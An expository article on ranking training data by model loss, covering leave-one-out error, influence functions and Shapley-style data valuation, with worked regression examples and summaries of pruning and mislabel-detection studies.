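# Ranking training data by model loss: leave-one-out error, influence estimates and their dependence on the trained model

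## What it means to rank training data by a model's loss

Some training examples help a machine-learning model more than others, and a few make it worse, for instance because someone recorded them wrongly. Ranking training data by model loss is a family of methods for sorting examples by usefulness. Each method involves training a model, looking at how its errors respond to each example, and giving each example a score. Engineers use the ranking to find faulty records, or to choose what to keep when training on everything costs too much. Some researchers want to use it to decide how much to pay people for their data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, imagine 1,000 patients whose medical histories train a model that predicts heart disease, and consider how to compensate each of them. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) considers the same problem for text that trains large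 language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

### Loss, gradient and validation set

A training point is one example in the training data, with its label if it has one, such as a photograph labeled "cat". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a large model has billions. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example, so lower is better. Classifiers commonly use the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss on the photograph is about 0.1 if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

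Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. For training points $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and parameters $\theta$, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write the result as

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

Each point contributes one term to the sum. Take a point away and its term disappears, so the minimum moves, usually by very little.

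The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which changing the parameters increases the loss fastest, and the rate of that increase. Training moves toward the minimum by repeatedly stepping in the opposite direction, normally using small batches of points in random order and starting from random parameters. A random seed fixes both the order and the starting parameters, so two runs with different seeds end at different parameters. The loss on a single point also has a gradient. If the gradients for two points have roughly the same direction, a small step against either one lowers the loss on both points. Much of the later mathematics relies on this fact.

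A large neural network can bring the loss on its training points close to zero by memorising them, so low training loss is weak evidence that the model has learned anything general. Practitioners therefore measure the effect of a training point on a held-out validation set, and they often keep a separate test set for the final result. The choice of validation set matters because a training point that helps on one set of held-out examples may have no effect on another.

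### Valuing, selecting and pruning

Data valuation gives every training point a score for its contribution to the model's performance, positive for help and negative for harm. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDataVal*, a benchmark of eleven such methods, define it in about those terms. Data selection has a different product, namely a subset. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, state the aim as choosing the part of the training set that gives the most accurate model on the test set. Pruning is selection by removal: rank the points by a score, drop the lowest, train on the rest. (Usage is loose, and some authors call any selection of a small subset pruning.)

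The highest-valued training points do not necessarily form a good subset. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain why in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. Most valuation methods identify necessary points, whose absence would hurt even with all the other data present, whereas a subset has to be sufficient on its own. For example, if a dataset holds two nearly identical photographs of a rare bird, removing either one has almost no effect because the other remains, so a score based on single removals puts both near zero. If both are removed, the model may never learn to recognize the bird.

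### Three kinds of score

The most direct way to find out what a point contributes is to retrain without it. The leave-one-out value is the validation performance after training on all the data minus the performance after retraining without the point. The method needs a validation set but no gradients, and it works for any kind of model, but it requires many training runs. Scoring $n$ points takes $n+1$ runs if training involves no randomness. With randomness, a single pair of runs mixes the effect of the point with the effect of the seed, so a careful measurement repeats the runs under many seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a measurement for 50 text sequences out of a training set of 1,024, using GPT2-small, a small language model, and 50 seeds. Each seed required one run on the full data and 50 runs that each left out one sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs. Scoring all 1,024 sequences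 would have taken 51,250.

An influence estimate approximates the leave-one-out value without any retraining. It starts from one trained model and calculates how the parameters would shift if the training point counted slightly less in the average, then how that shift would change the validation loss. The calculation uses the gradient of the training point's loss, the gradient of the validation loss, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves. Some methods for LLMs leave out the Hessian and score a training example by how closely its gradient matches those of the validation examples; *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) lists TracIn and LESS among them. The theory behind the full estimate assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that the model sits at its minimum, and neural networks satisfy neither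 condition in general. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses influence only as a secondary signal, after it behaved oddly on a very small training set.

Difficulty scores take the least computation. They come directly from a point's own loss, error, gradient size or learning history. Some, such as the EL2N score, measure the size of the model's error early in training, while others count how often the model unlearns a point. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word or word fragment, is a common choice for language models. One trained model is enough in principle, though averaging over several gives steadier scores. Many difficulty scores don't require gradients for individual points, and none requires a validation set. However, they have no sign to show whether a point helps or harms the model. A high loss means that the point is hard for the model, and the user has to make a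 separate assumption about whether hard points help. Pandia and colleagues describe the usual assumption, the intuition that harder examples are more informative.

### The pruning experiment

Researchers mostly judge these scores by pruning with them. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, describe a typical version, here with their settings for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

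1. Score every training point. They trained ten neural networks from different random starts on 45,000 images and averaged each image's score over the ten.
2. Sort the images from the lowest score to the highest.
3. Remove a growing share from the bottom of the list, in steps of 2,250 images, or 5% of the data.
4. At each step, retrain from scratch on what remains and measure accuracy on 10,000 test images. They did this three times per step, again from different random starts.
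5. Do the same with the images in random order.

Retraining from scratch matters because a model that has already seen the discarded images keeps some of what it learned from them. The result is a curve of accuracy against the share of images removed. With two popular difficulty scores, Freese and Theunissen could remove about 40% of the CIFAR-10 images with negligible loss of accuracy. At that point, models trained on the scored subsets were about two percentage points more accurate than those trained on random subsets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they could remove about 90%, and the advantage over random removal was even smaller. When almost no images remained, random removal gave better models.

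Studies of data valuation often remove training points from either end of the ranking. Ghorbani and Zou removed the most valuable points first, expecting accuracy to fall quickly. When they removed the least valuable points first, accuracy improved. Jiang and colleagues removed the most valuable points first on small classification tasks with 1,000 training points, a fifth of them mislabeled, and included a baseline that assigned values at random. Leave-one-out values did only slightly better than the random ones.

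Random removal is the right comparison for a pruning score because most large datasets repeat themselves. If a dataset can lose half its points without harm, pruning by almost any score will barely change performance at first, and comparing the pruned model with the full-data model gives the score credit for the redundancy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) scored 62,562 reasoning examples for structure (a property of the text, so not a loss-based score) and kept the top quarter. The resulting model averaged 69.5, the same as with all the data, but a random quarter gave 69.0. The advantage over random selection predicted before the experiment was more than two points.

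There is also a mathematical reason, which Ayed and Hayou (2023) work out in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*. A random subset has the same distribution as the full data, so as the dataset grows, the average loss on the subset approaches the expected loss on new examples, which is what training should minimize. Keeping only the points on one side of a score threshold changes the distribution. The average loss then approaches the expected loss for a different population, and its minimum can lie somewhere else. If it does, collecting more data does not remove the resulting error. Ayed and Hayou argue that this is why most score-based methods do worse than random pruning when they keep 30% of the data or less.

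Loss-based selection for LLMs has the same problem. *PPL-Factory* (2026) compares subsets of a mathematics training set for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model. The table gives the reported accuracy, in percent, for two of its methods.

| Share of data kept | Random | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58.09 | 56.33 |
| 5% | 64.17 | 60.88 |
| 10% | 65.67 | 59.71 |

Choosing the hardest examples did worse than choosing at random at every subset size, and increasing the hard subset from 5% to 10% made its result slightly worse. Another selection method in the same comparison reached 72.46 at 10%, so this doesn't rule out every score. But random selection needs no model, while a loss-based score needs at least one, so the score is only worth computing if it beats random selection.

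### Where the scores come from

The underlying idea predates its use on neural networks. Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) studied how a statistical estimate responds to a little extra weight on one possible observation, which is essentially the estimate's first derivative. The response of an average grows without limit as the observation becomes more extreme, while the response of a median levels off, which is why statisticians call the median robust.

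Three years later Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, took up actual deletion. Cook proposed to remove one observation, refit the regression, and measure how far the coefficients move relative to their uncertainty. For $n$ observations this seems to require $n+1$ regressions, but in linear regression the algebra gives the answer from the full fit alone:

$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{v_i}{1-v_i}.$$

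Here $p$ is the number of coefficients, $t_i$ is the standardised error of the fit at observation $i$, and $v_i$ measures how much the observation can pull the fit because of where its inputs lie. An observation is influential only if it has both an error and some pull. Cook's first example used sixteen yearly observations of US employment, from 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest standardised error, but removing 1951 changed the coefficients most, so ranking by error gave a different order from ranking by the effect of removal.

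Regression diagnostics multiplied after that, and Chatterjee and Hadi (1986) complained of a "bewilderingly large number" of them in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*. Machine learning researchers made little use of the approach until Koh and Liang adapted influence functions to modern models, using approximations that avoid writing out the Hessian. They wanted to explain predictions by tracing them to training points, and to find errors in datasets. Ghorbani and Zou then focused on how to value data fairly.

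### Two questions about any such score

It is unclear whether a loss-based score is a property of a data point alone or of the point together with a particular model. Ghorbani and Zou take the second view, defining a point's value relative to the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd add the model's architecture and even the random seed. Dependence on the task is reasonable, but dependence on the seed is harder to accept, particularly if the score affects someone's payment. According to *f-INE* (2025), Wang and Jia found in 2023 that randomness in training can make rankings by data value highly inconsistent. Dependence on the model also matters in practice, because a team that wants to save money will score its data with a proxy model that is smaller or more briefly trained than the one it means to build, and the ranking has to hold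 for the final model too. Freese and Theunissen scored and retrained with the same architecture and training procedure, so their curves don't show whether a ranking carries over to a different model.

To compare two rankings of the same points, researchers commonly use the Spearman correlation. It replaces each score by its rank and measures how well the ranks agree, from 1 for identical order through 0 for no relation to −1 for exact reversal. Without ties the formula is

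$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of point $i$. If two training runs rank four points identically except for swapping the first two, $\rho$ is 0.8. The figure covers the whole list, so two rankings can correlate well and still disagree about which points fall below a pruning threshold. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) found high Spearman correlations among six difficulty scores on CIFAR-10, which suggests that something about difficulty does belong to the images. But after 180 epochs (passes through the data) the training loss of one network no longer correlated with the other scores, perhaps because the network had memorised nearly everything. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, arrive at a similarly mixed picture. Scores from single runs are noisy, most scores track one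 common notion of difficulty, and some examples are far more sensitive than others to the choice of architecture.

Mislabelled points and rare but correct ones can both have a high loss, so the score alone may not distinguish them. A mislabelled point has a high loss because its label contradicts those of similar points, while a rare point can have one because the model has seen few examples like it. The mislabelled point should be deleted, but the rare one may be the most useful in the dataset. Freese and Theunissen replaced 30% of their training labels with wrong ones and, as before, pruned the lowest-scoring points first. The mislabelled images mostly had high scores, so pruning removed correctly labelled images instead, and accuracy collapsed. Pruning the highest-scoring points first made accuracy rise initially. That remedy works if one already knows that the highest-scoring points are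 mostly mislabelled.

Measuring the effect of removing a data point also doesn't show whether the point is an error, so Cook's formula can't be used to check whether the 1951 figure is correct. Cook remarks that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War, which is a reason to think the figure was correct and the year unusual, but that information came from outside the data.

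## Leave-one-out error: retraining without one point

Let $N$ be the full training set, and let $U(S)$ be the validation performance of the model that a training procedure produces from a subset $S$. In symbols, the leave-one-out value of point $i$ is

$$\phi_i = U(N) - U(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

$U$ can be any score for which higher is better, and for classifiers it is usually accuracy. If $U$ is the negative validation loss, a point's value is the validation loss without the point minus the validation loss with it. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) and many other papers call this value the leave-one-out error, although a high value means that the point helps the model.

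### Four points and a line

A dataset of four points is small enough to do by hand. The model is a line through the origin, $y = wx$, with one parameter. The training points are A (1, 1), B (2, 2), C (3, 3) and D (4, 0). The first three lie exactly on $y = x$, and D is wrong: it should have been (4, 4). Least squares chooses the slope that minimises the sum of squared errors, which gives

$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{1+4+9+0}{1+4+9+16} = \frac{14}{30} \approx 0.467.$$

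So one bad record lowers the slope from 1 to less than 0.5. The validation set is the single point (2, 2), where the squared loss is $(2-2w)^2 \approx 1.138$.

Removing a point takes its term out of both sums. Without C, for example, the numerator falls from 14 to 5 and the denominator from 30 to 21, so the slope is 0.238 and the validation loss rises from 1.138 to 2.322. C's value is the difference between the two losses, 1.184.

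| Point removed | New slope | Validation loss | Leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13/29 = 0.448 | 1.218 | +0.080 |
| B | 10/26 = 0.385 | 1.515 | +0.377 |
| C | 5/21 = 0.238 | 2.322 | +1.184 |
| D | 14/14 = 1.000 | 0.000 | −1.138 |

The ranking correctly puts D last. It also puts C well above B, even though B coincides with the validation point, because C lies further out and counteracts D more strongly.

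C has a high value because of D's error. Without D, the remaining three points lie on one line, and any one of them is enough to fix the slope at 1. Removing A, B or C then changes nothing, so all three have a value of exactly zero, even though C was the most valuable point in the dataset before D was deleted and has not itself changed.

### Cross-validation error and self-influence

Two other quantities with confusingly similar names come from the same retrained models. Leave-one-out cross-validation measures each retrained model's loss on the point it didn't see. For A, B, C and D these losses are 0.304, 1.515, 5.224 and 16. Their average, 5.761, estimates the model's loss on new data and is well above the full model's average loss of 1.867 on its training points. This average evaluates the model and the training procedure without assigning credit to individual points.

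Self-influence is the rise in the loss on a point when training leaves that point out. The full model's squared loss on D is 3.484 and the model trained without D has a loss of 16 there, so D's self-influence is 12.516. For C, B and A the figures are 2.664, 0.377 and 0.020. Self-influence is the leave-one-out value a point would get if it were its own validation set. B is at the same place as the validation point, so its self-influence equals its leave-one-out value. When training reaches the exact minimum, self-influence can't be negative, because including a point never makes the fit to that point worse. Self-influence therefore shows that D has the strongest effect on its own prediction, but not whether that effect is harmful.

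### Residual, leverage and Cook's distance

For linear regression, one fit is enough to get all of these numbers exactly. The calculation uses two properties of each point. The residual $e_i$ is the recorded $y$ minus the fitted one. The leverage $h_i$ measures how unusual the point's inputs are, and Covert and Lee (2022), in *Instance explanations*, a University of Washington lecture, define it through the sensitivity of the fit: if the recorded $y_i$ goes up by one, the model's own prediction for point $i$ goes up by $h_i$. (They call leverage "self-influence" too, but it is a different quantity from the loss difference above.) Leverage lies between 0 and 1. For a line through the origin it is $x_i^2/\sum_j x_j^2$, and the slope after removing point $i$ is

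$$w_{-i} = w - \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j^2}\cdot\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

For D, $e_i/(1-h_i)$ is −1.867/0.467 = −4, which is D's error from the line through the other three points. Multiplying by 4/30 gives −0.533, and subtracting that from the four-point slope, 0.467, gives a slope of 1, as in the table.

Cook's distance, which the previous section gave in terms of standardised errors, summarises how far all the fitted values move when a point leaves. With the plain residual it reads

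$$D_i = \frac{e_i^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2},$$

where $p$ is the number of coefficients, here 1, and $s^2$ is the sum of squared residuals divided by $n-p$, here 7.467/3 = 2.489.

| Point | Residual | Leverage | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.533 | 0.033 | 0.004 |
| B | 1.067 | 0.133 | 0.081 |
| C | 1.600 | 0.300 | 0.630 |
| D | −1.867 | 0.533 | 3.429 |

A point's effect is its error multiplied by a factor for its unusual position. C and D have residuals of similar size, but D's Cook's distance is more than five times as large, mostly because of its leverage. High leverage also makes an error look smaller than it is. D is 4 away from the line defined by the correct points, but its residual in the full fit is under 2 because including D moves the line closer to it.

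Cook's distance is never negative, so C and D both count as influential. Only the validation point shows that one helps and the other harms.

### Two identical points

Leave-one-out error understates the value of near-copies, as with the two bird photographs in the previous section. The effect is exact for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training point. Suppose the training set holds two identical photographs of a cat and one of a dog, and the validation set is another cat photograph, closer to the two copies than to the dog. The classifier scores 1 if it labels the validation photograph correctly and 0 if it doesn't. With all three training points the score is 1. Removing either copy leaves the score at 1, so each copy has a leave-one-out value of zero. Removing both lowers the score to 0, because the dog photograph is then the closest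 training point and the classifier labels the cat "dog". Removing only the dog photograph also leaves the score at 1, so all three points have a leave-one-out value of zero.

Exact copies are only the plainest case. Jia, Wu and colleagues, in *Scalability vs. Utility*, derive the leave-one-out value for a classifier that consults the $K$ nearest training points, when $U$ is the share of the $K$ that carry the correct label. A point outside the nearest $K$ has value zero. For a point inside, the value is

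$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\mathbf 1[\text{its label is correct}] - \mathbf 1[\text{the label of neighbour } K+1 \text{ is correct}]\right),$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Neighbour $K+1$ appears in the formula because it moves up when a closer point leaves. A correctly labelled point gets credit only if its replacement has the wrong label, so in any well-populated region of correct data the values are all zero.

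The leave-one-out result of zero correctly measures the effect of removing this one record and keeping all the others, but it is a poor basis for paying the two people who each supplied the cat photograph.

### The Shapley value

Ghorbani and Zou replied to this problem in 2019 with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Imagine the training points arriving one at a time in random order, with a retraining after each arrival. Each point receives the change in performance that its arrival causes, and its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

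$$\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\\ |S|=k-1}}\left[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\right].$$

In the cat example, whichever copy is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the later copy adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 1/2, and the dog has a value of 0.

The inner sum and the binomial coefficient together give the point's average contribution to subsets of one particular size. Call this average $z_i(c)$ for subsets of $c$ other points. A whole family of scores, the semivalues, then has the form

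$$\phi_i = \sum_{c=0}^{n-1}\alpha_c\, z_i(c),$$

with weights $\alpha_c$ that add up to 1. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, work out the weights for three members of the family. The Shapley value weights every size equally, $\alpha_c = 1/n$. The leave-one-out value puts all its weight on the largest subset, $c = n-1$. The Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power, has bell-shaped weights that favour subsets of about half the data.

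The four-point dataset shows the effect of changing the weights. If the slope is taken to be zero when there are no data, point A contributes 4 on average when it arrives first, 0.152 when it arrives second, 0.121 third and 0.080 last. The last figure is its leave-one-out value, and the average of all four, 1.088, is its Shapley value. The Shapley values of B, C and D are 1.351, 1.774 and −1.351. The four points stay in the same order as under leave-one-out, but C's value is now 1.6 times A's instead of 15 times. Most of A's value arises because A alone is enough to find the right slope. It also depends on the convention about the empty dataset, which accounts for 1.0 of the value of each correct point.

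Ghorbani and Zou argued for the Shapley value on grounds of fairness, listing three conditions: a point that never changes performance should get zero, two points with the same effect on every subset should get the same value, and values computed for separate performance scores should add up when the scores do. Every semivalue, including leave-one-out, meets all three, so they were not quite right that leave-one-out fails such conditions and that only the Shapley value, up to a constant factor, meets them. Among semivalues, only the Shapley value also meets a fourth condition, efficiency, under which the values of all points add up to the performance of the full model (less whatever an empty dataset would score). In the cat example, the leave-one-out values add up to zero, although the classifier scores 1. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, consider efficiency inessential in machine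 learning, since multiplying every value by the same constant breaks it and leaves the ranking unchanged. The fairness argument is therefore much stronger for payments than for rankings.

Duplicates remain a problem even for payments. Han and colleagues study contributors who enter a copy of their own data under a second name. In their example, a contributor adds 3 to an empty pool, 2 on average to a pool with one other member, and 1 to a pool with both others. The Shapley payment is the average, 2. After copying, the two identities together collect 7/3, although the copy adds no information. Han and colleagues prove that under the Shapley value such copying never lowers the total payment, provided that contributions shrink as the pool grows. In the same example, the Banzhaf total stays at 2. Leave-one-out cuts the contributor's payment from 1 to nothing, which discourages copying but would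 also penalize honest contributors whose data happened to coincide.

Averaging over subset sizes also loses information. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, describe three clients who pool data, with a validation set drawn equally from three sources. In one case, each client covers a different source. In the other, clients 1 and 2 hold the same data covering two sources, and client 3 covers the third. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so the values can't show that in the second case clients 1 and 3 together are as good as all three, while clients 1 and 2 are not. Leave-one-out does better here, giving 0, 0 and 1/3 in the second case. But Wang and colleagues prove that without assumptions about $U$, neither score can compare two subsets more reliably than a guess. They also show that if swapping a bad point for a clean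 one never hurts, whatever the other data, the points with the highest Shapley values are the clean ones.

### Early comparisons on bad data

Finding mislabelled points is close to that favourable case, and it was the first test researchers used. Ghorbani and Zou tried it on three small problems: a spam filter with 3,000 training messages, 600 of them with flipped labels, and two image classifiers, a logistic regression for flowers and a small neural network for clothing, each with 1,000 training images, 100 of them mislabelled. They inspected the points from the lowest value upward and measured how quickly they found the wrong labels. They found them fastest with the Shapley ranking on all three problems. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flower classifier, but on the other two problems it was about as good as inspecting points at random.

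In 2021 Jia and colleagues repeated the test on clothing images and added other tests, and the Shapley methods again performed better. In one experiment, they trained a digit classifier on 1,000 MNIST images for use on USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits. They valued each training image by its effect on USPS performance, kept only the images with positive values and retrained. Selection by sampled Shapley values raised accuracy on USPS from 31.7% to 44.9%, while selection by leave-one-out values lowered it to 29.4%.

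Kwon and Zou ran the broadest of these early comparisons, using logistic regression on fifteen datasets with 10% of the labels flipped. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged points that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled points that are flagged. They also trained models on a quarter of the data, sampling points in proportion to their value and excluding those with negative values. Their method, Beta Shapley, is a semivalue with adjustable weights, and the version in the table gives more weight to small subsets.

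| Score | Detection (F1) | Accuracy with a quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Shapley | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta Shapley, small subsets favoured | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Random sampling | – | 0.722 |

The leave-one-out F1 is very poor. Flagging every point as mislabelled would score 0.18. Using only the smallest subsets gave 0.442, slightly worse than Beta Shapley, because a model with almost no data often fails to train properly.

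These results are several years old and come from small datasets and simple models, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is for a modern network. But leave-one-out performs poorly for a general reason, and the problem gets worse with more data.

### Why one point matters less as the data grow

Copying the four-point dataset 100 times gives 400 points, with the same slope of 0.467 and a quarter of the data still wrong. Removing one copy of D changes the slope only from 0.467 to 0.469, and the value of that copy is −0.011, about a hundredth of D's value in the original dataset. Leverage explains most of this decrease. The leverages of all points always add up to the number of coefficients, so with more points each one has less. In general, a single term in an average of $n$ losses has a weight of $1/n$, and removing it moves the parameters by roughly that order.

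The effect on validation performance can shrink even faster. If the validation data resemble the training data, a well-fitted model is near the minimum of the validation loss, where small parameter changes barely affect the loss. Kwon and Zou give a rate of $1/n^2$ when $U$ is a log-likelihood, under mild conditions. In an experiment with 200 training points, they compared the average contributions of clean and mislabelled points at each subset size. The two groups were clearly separated in small subsets but overlapped in subsets of more than about 150 points. Leave-one-out error measures a point's contribution only to the largest subset, which contains all the other training points.

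Jia and colleagues make a related argument for training procedures that limit the influence of any one record, for instance to protect privacy. They derive upper bounds on the largest leave-one-out value and the largest Shapley value, and the leave-one-out bound falls faster as the dataset grows. This does not prove that the leave-one-out values themselves are smaller than the Shapley values, but it agrees with the experiments.

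Accuracy is a coarse measure of leave-one-out error because it changes in steps. With 1,000 validation images, the smallest possible change is 0.001, and if removing a training point flips no predictions, the measured change is exactly zero. In a large dataset, this will be true of most removals unless randomness in training flips some predictions.

### The cost of retraining

The brute-force method is practical when training is fast and the dataset is modest. Covert and Lee mention linear regression and random forests as examples. For logistic regression, starting each retraining from the full model's parameters saves time and is safe because the loss has a single minimum. A neural network's loss can have more than one minimum, so the same shortcut may not give the same result as training from scratch. If one training run takes an hour, scoring a million points takes 114 years of computing.

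Smaller effects require even more computation to measure. Suppose the leave-one-out value falls as $1/n$ while the random variation between training runs stays the same size. Averaging over $r$ runs reduces that variation by a factor of $\sqrt r$, so $r$ must grow as $n^2$ to keep it below the effect. Doubling the dataset then requires four times as many runs for each of twice as many points, or eight times as many runs in all, each on more data.

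Exact Shapley values take far more computation, since they involve every subset of the data and the number of subsets doubles with each added point. Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders of the points instead. They add one point at a time in each order, retrain at every step, and stop once performance is within a small tolerance of the full model's, counting the remaining contributions as zero. Jia and colleagues found that this sampling could handle about a thousand points with simple models. Exact values are practical for nearest-neighbour classifiers, because these need no training and only the closest points affect a prediction. Jia (2020), in *What is my data worth?*, reports exact Shapley values for 1.5 million images, computed in a few seconds per test image. These values are specific to a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the ranking may differ for a neural network trained on the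 same images.

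## Influence functions: estimating the effect of removal without retraining

Influence functions extend the one-fit calculation for linear regression to other models, but only approximately. They calculate how fast the trained parameters begin to move as a training point loses weight, and assume the parameters keep moving at that rate until the weight reaches zero.

### The derivation

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, derive the estimate by changing the weight of one term in the training objective. If point $i$ loses a weight of $\epsilon$, the trained parameters become

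$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n L(z_j,\theta) - \epsilon L(z_i,\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives ordinary training, and setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ cancels the term for point $i$, which gives the retrained parameters $\theta_{-i}$. The definition requires a unique minimum, because if many parameter settings fit the data equally well, the retrained model could be any of them.

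The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every $\epsilon$

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \nabla L(z_j,\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon\nabla L(z_i,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Since the left side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ changes, its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. At $\epsilon=0$ this gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta),$$

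where $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss. The second assumption enters here, because $H$ must have an inverse. If the training loss is completely flat in some direction, the curvature there is zero and the equation doesn't determine how far the parameters move. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, secure both conditions by assuming a strictly convex loss with a positive-definite Hessian, which neural networks don't have in general.

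The third step extends the initial rate of change all the way to $\epsilon = 1/n$:

$$\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta \approx \frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

This is accurate only if removing the point changes little. The chain rule then converts the parameter shift into a change in the validation loss, again assuming that the shift is small enough to treat that loss as a straight line:

$$\phi_i \approx \frac1n\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

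A positive result means the point is helpful, because removing it would raise the validation loss. The leave-one-out value uses the same sign convention. Many papers, including Zhu and Cangelosi's, instead calculate the effect of adding weight to a point, so a negative result means the point is helpful.

### The four points again

In the earlier example of a line through the origin, the Hessian is a single number. The average squared loss over A (1, 1), B (2, 2), C (3, 3) and D (4, 0) has a second derivative of $2\times30/4 = 15$. D's loss has a gradient of 14.93 at the fitted slope of 0.467, so the estimated shift in the slope after removing D is $14.93/(4\times15) = 0.249$. The validation loss at (2, 2) has a gradient of −4.267, and multiplying this by the shift gives an estimated change in validation loss of −1.062.

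| Point | Estimated slope shift | True slope shift | Ratio | Influence estimate | Leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.018 | −0.018 | 0.967 | +0.076 | +0.080 |
| B | −0.071 | −0.082 | 0.867 | +0.303 | +0.377 |
| C | −0.160 | −0.229 | 0.700 | +0.683 | +1.184 |
| D | +0.249 | +0.533 | 0.467 | −1.062 | −1.138 |

The estimates rank the points correctly but understate every shift. The ratio of the estimated shift to the true one is exactly one minus the point's leverage, because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, including the point being removed. The curvature is proportional to $\sum x^2$, and D contributes 16 of its 30 units. Removing D therefore leaves less than half the curvature, and the slope moves more than twice as far as estimated.

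The final estimate for D looks accurate only because two errors nearly cancel. Removing D moves the slope toward 1, where the validation loss flattens, so the straight-line approximation overstates the fall in the loss. This offsets the understated shift in the slope. With the correct shift of 0.533, the chain rule would give −2.276, twice the true value. Removing C moves the slope away from 1, where the loss gets steeper, so both errors make the estimate too small. C's final estimate is therefore the least accurate of the four, even though the shift is least accurate for D.

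Influence functions are thus least accurate at estimating the parameter shift for points with unusual inputs, which are often the points that someone checking a dataset most wants to find. The typical error depends on the size of the model relative to the data. Leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so a regression with 10 coefficients and 10,000 points has an average leverage of 0.001, and the typical error is negligible. With as many coefficients as points, the average leverage is 1 and the approximation fails.

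### Rescaled influence functions

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects the shift by using the loss's curvature on the data without the point. This amounts to one step of Newton's method, which approximates the loss with a parabola of the same slope and curvature and moves to its minimum. The squared loss of a linear regression is already a parabola, so one step gives the exact retrained parameters. Daryl Pregibon had noticed by 1981 that one step is also very accurate for logistic regression.

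For models of this type, there is no need to invert a new Hessian for each point. Dividing the ordinary parameter shift by $1-h_i$ gives the same result, where $h_i$ is a generalised leverage. In two-class logistic regression it is

$$h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H_{\text{sum}}^{-1}x_i,$$

with $p_i$ the predicted probability and $H_{\text{sum}}$ the Hessian of the summed loss. For D the correction turns 0.249 into 0.533. Rubinstein and Hopkins then compute the loss directly at the shifted parameters, which in the four-point example gives the leave-one-out values exactly. They found that using the chain rule instead made little difference in their own experiments, where the shifts were presumably smaller.

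Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method with logistic regression on five datasets of photographs, emails and sounds, using fixed numerical features. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points at a time, retrained, and compared the actual changes in predictions and losses with the estimated ones. The rescaled estimates were close to the true values in almost every case, while ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the changes. The results are shown in scatter plots, with no summary figure for accuracy. The rescaled estimates were visibly less accurate on the sound recordings, and on film reviews when few training examples remained. In another test, they added a mislabelled image to the training set and estimated how removing it would change the prediction for the same image. The rescaled estimate was again much closer to the true change than the ordinary one.

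The ranking depends more on how much the correction varies between points than on its size. If every point has about the same leverage, rescaling multiplies all the shifts by about the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Rubinstein and Hopkins think this explains why influence functions often rank removals well while underestimating their effects. On their cat-and-dog dataset, however, ordinary influence functions also ranked the removed sets incorrectly.

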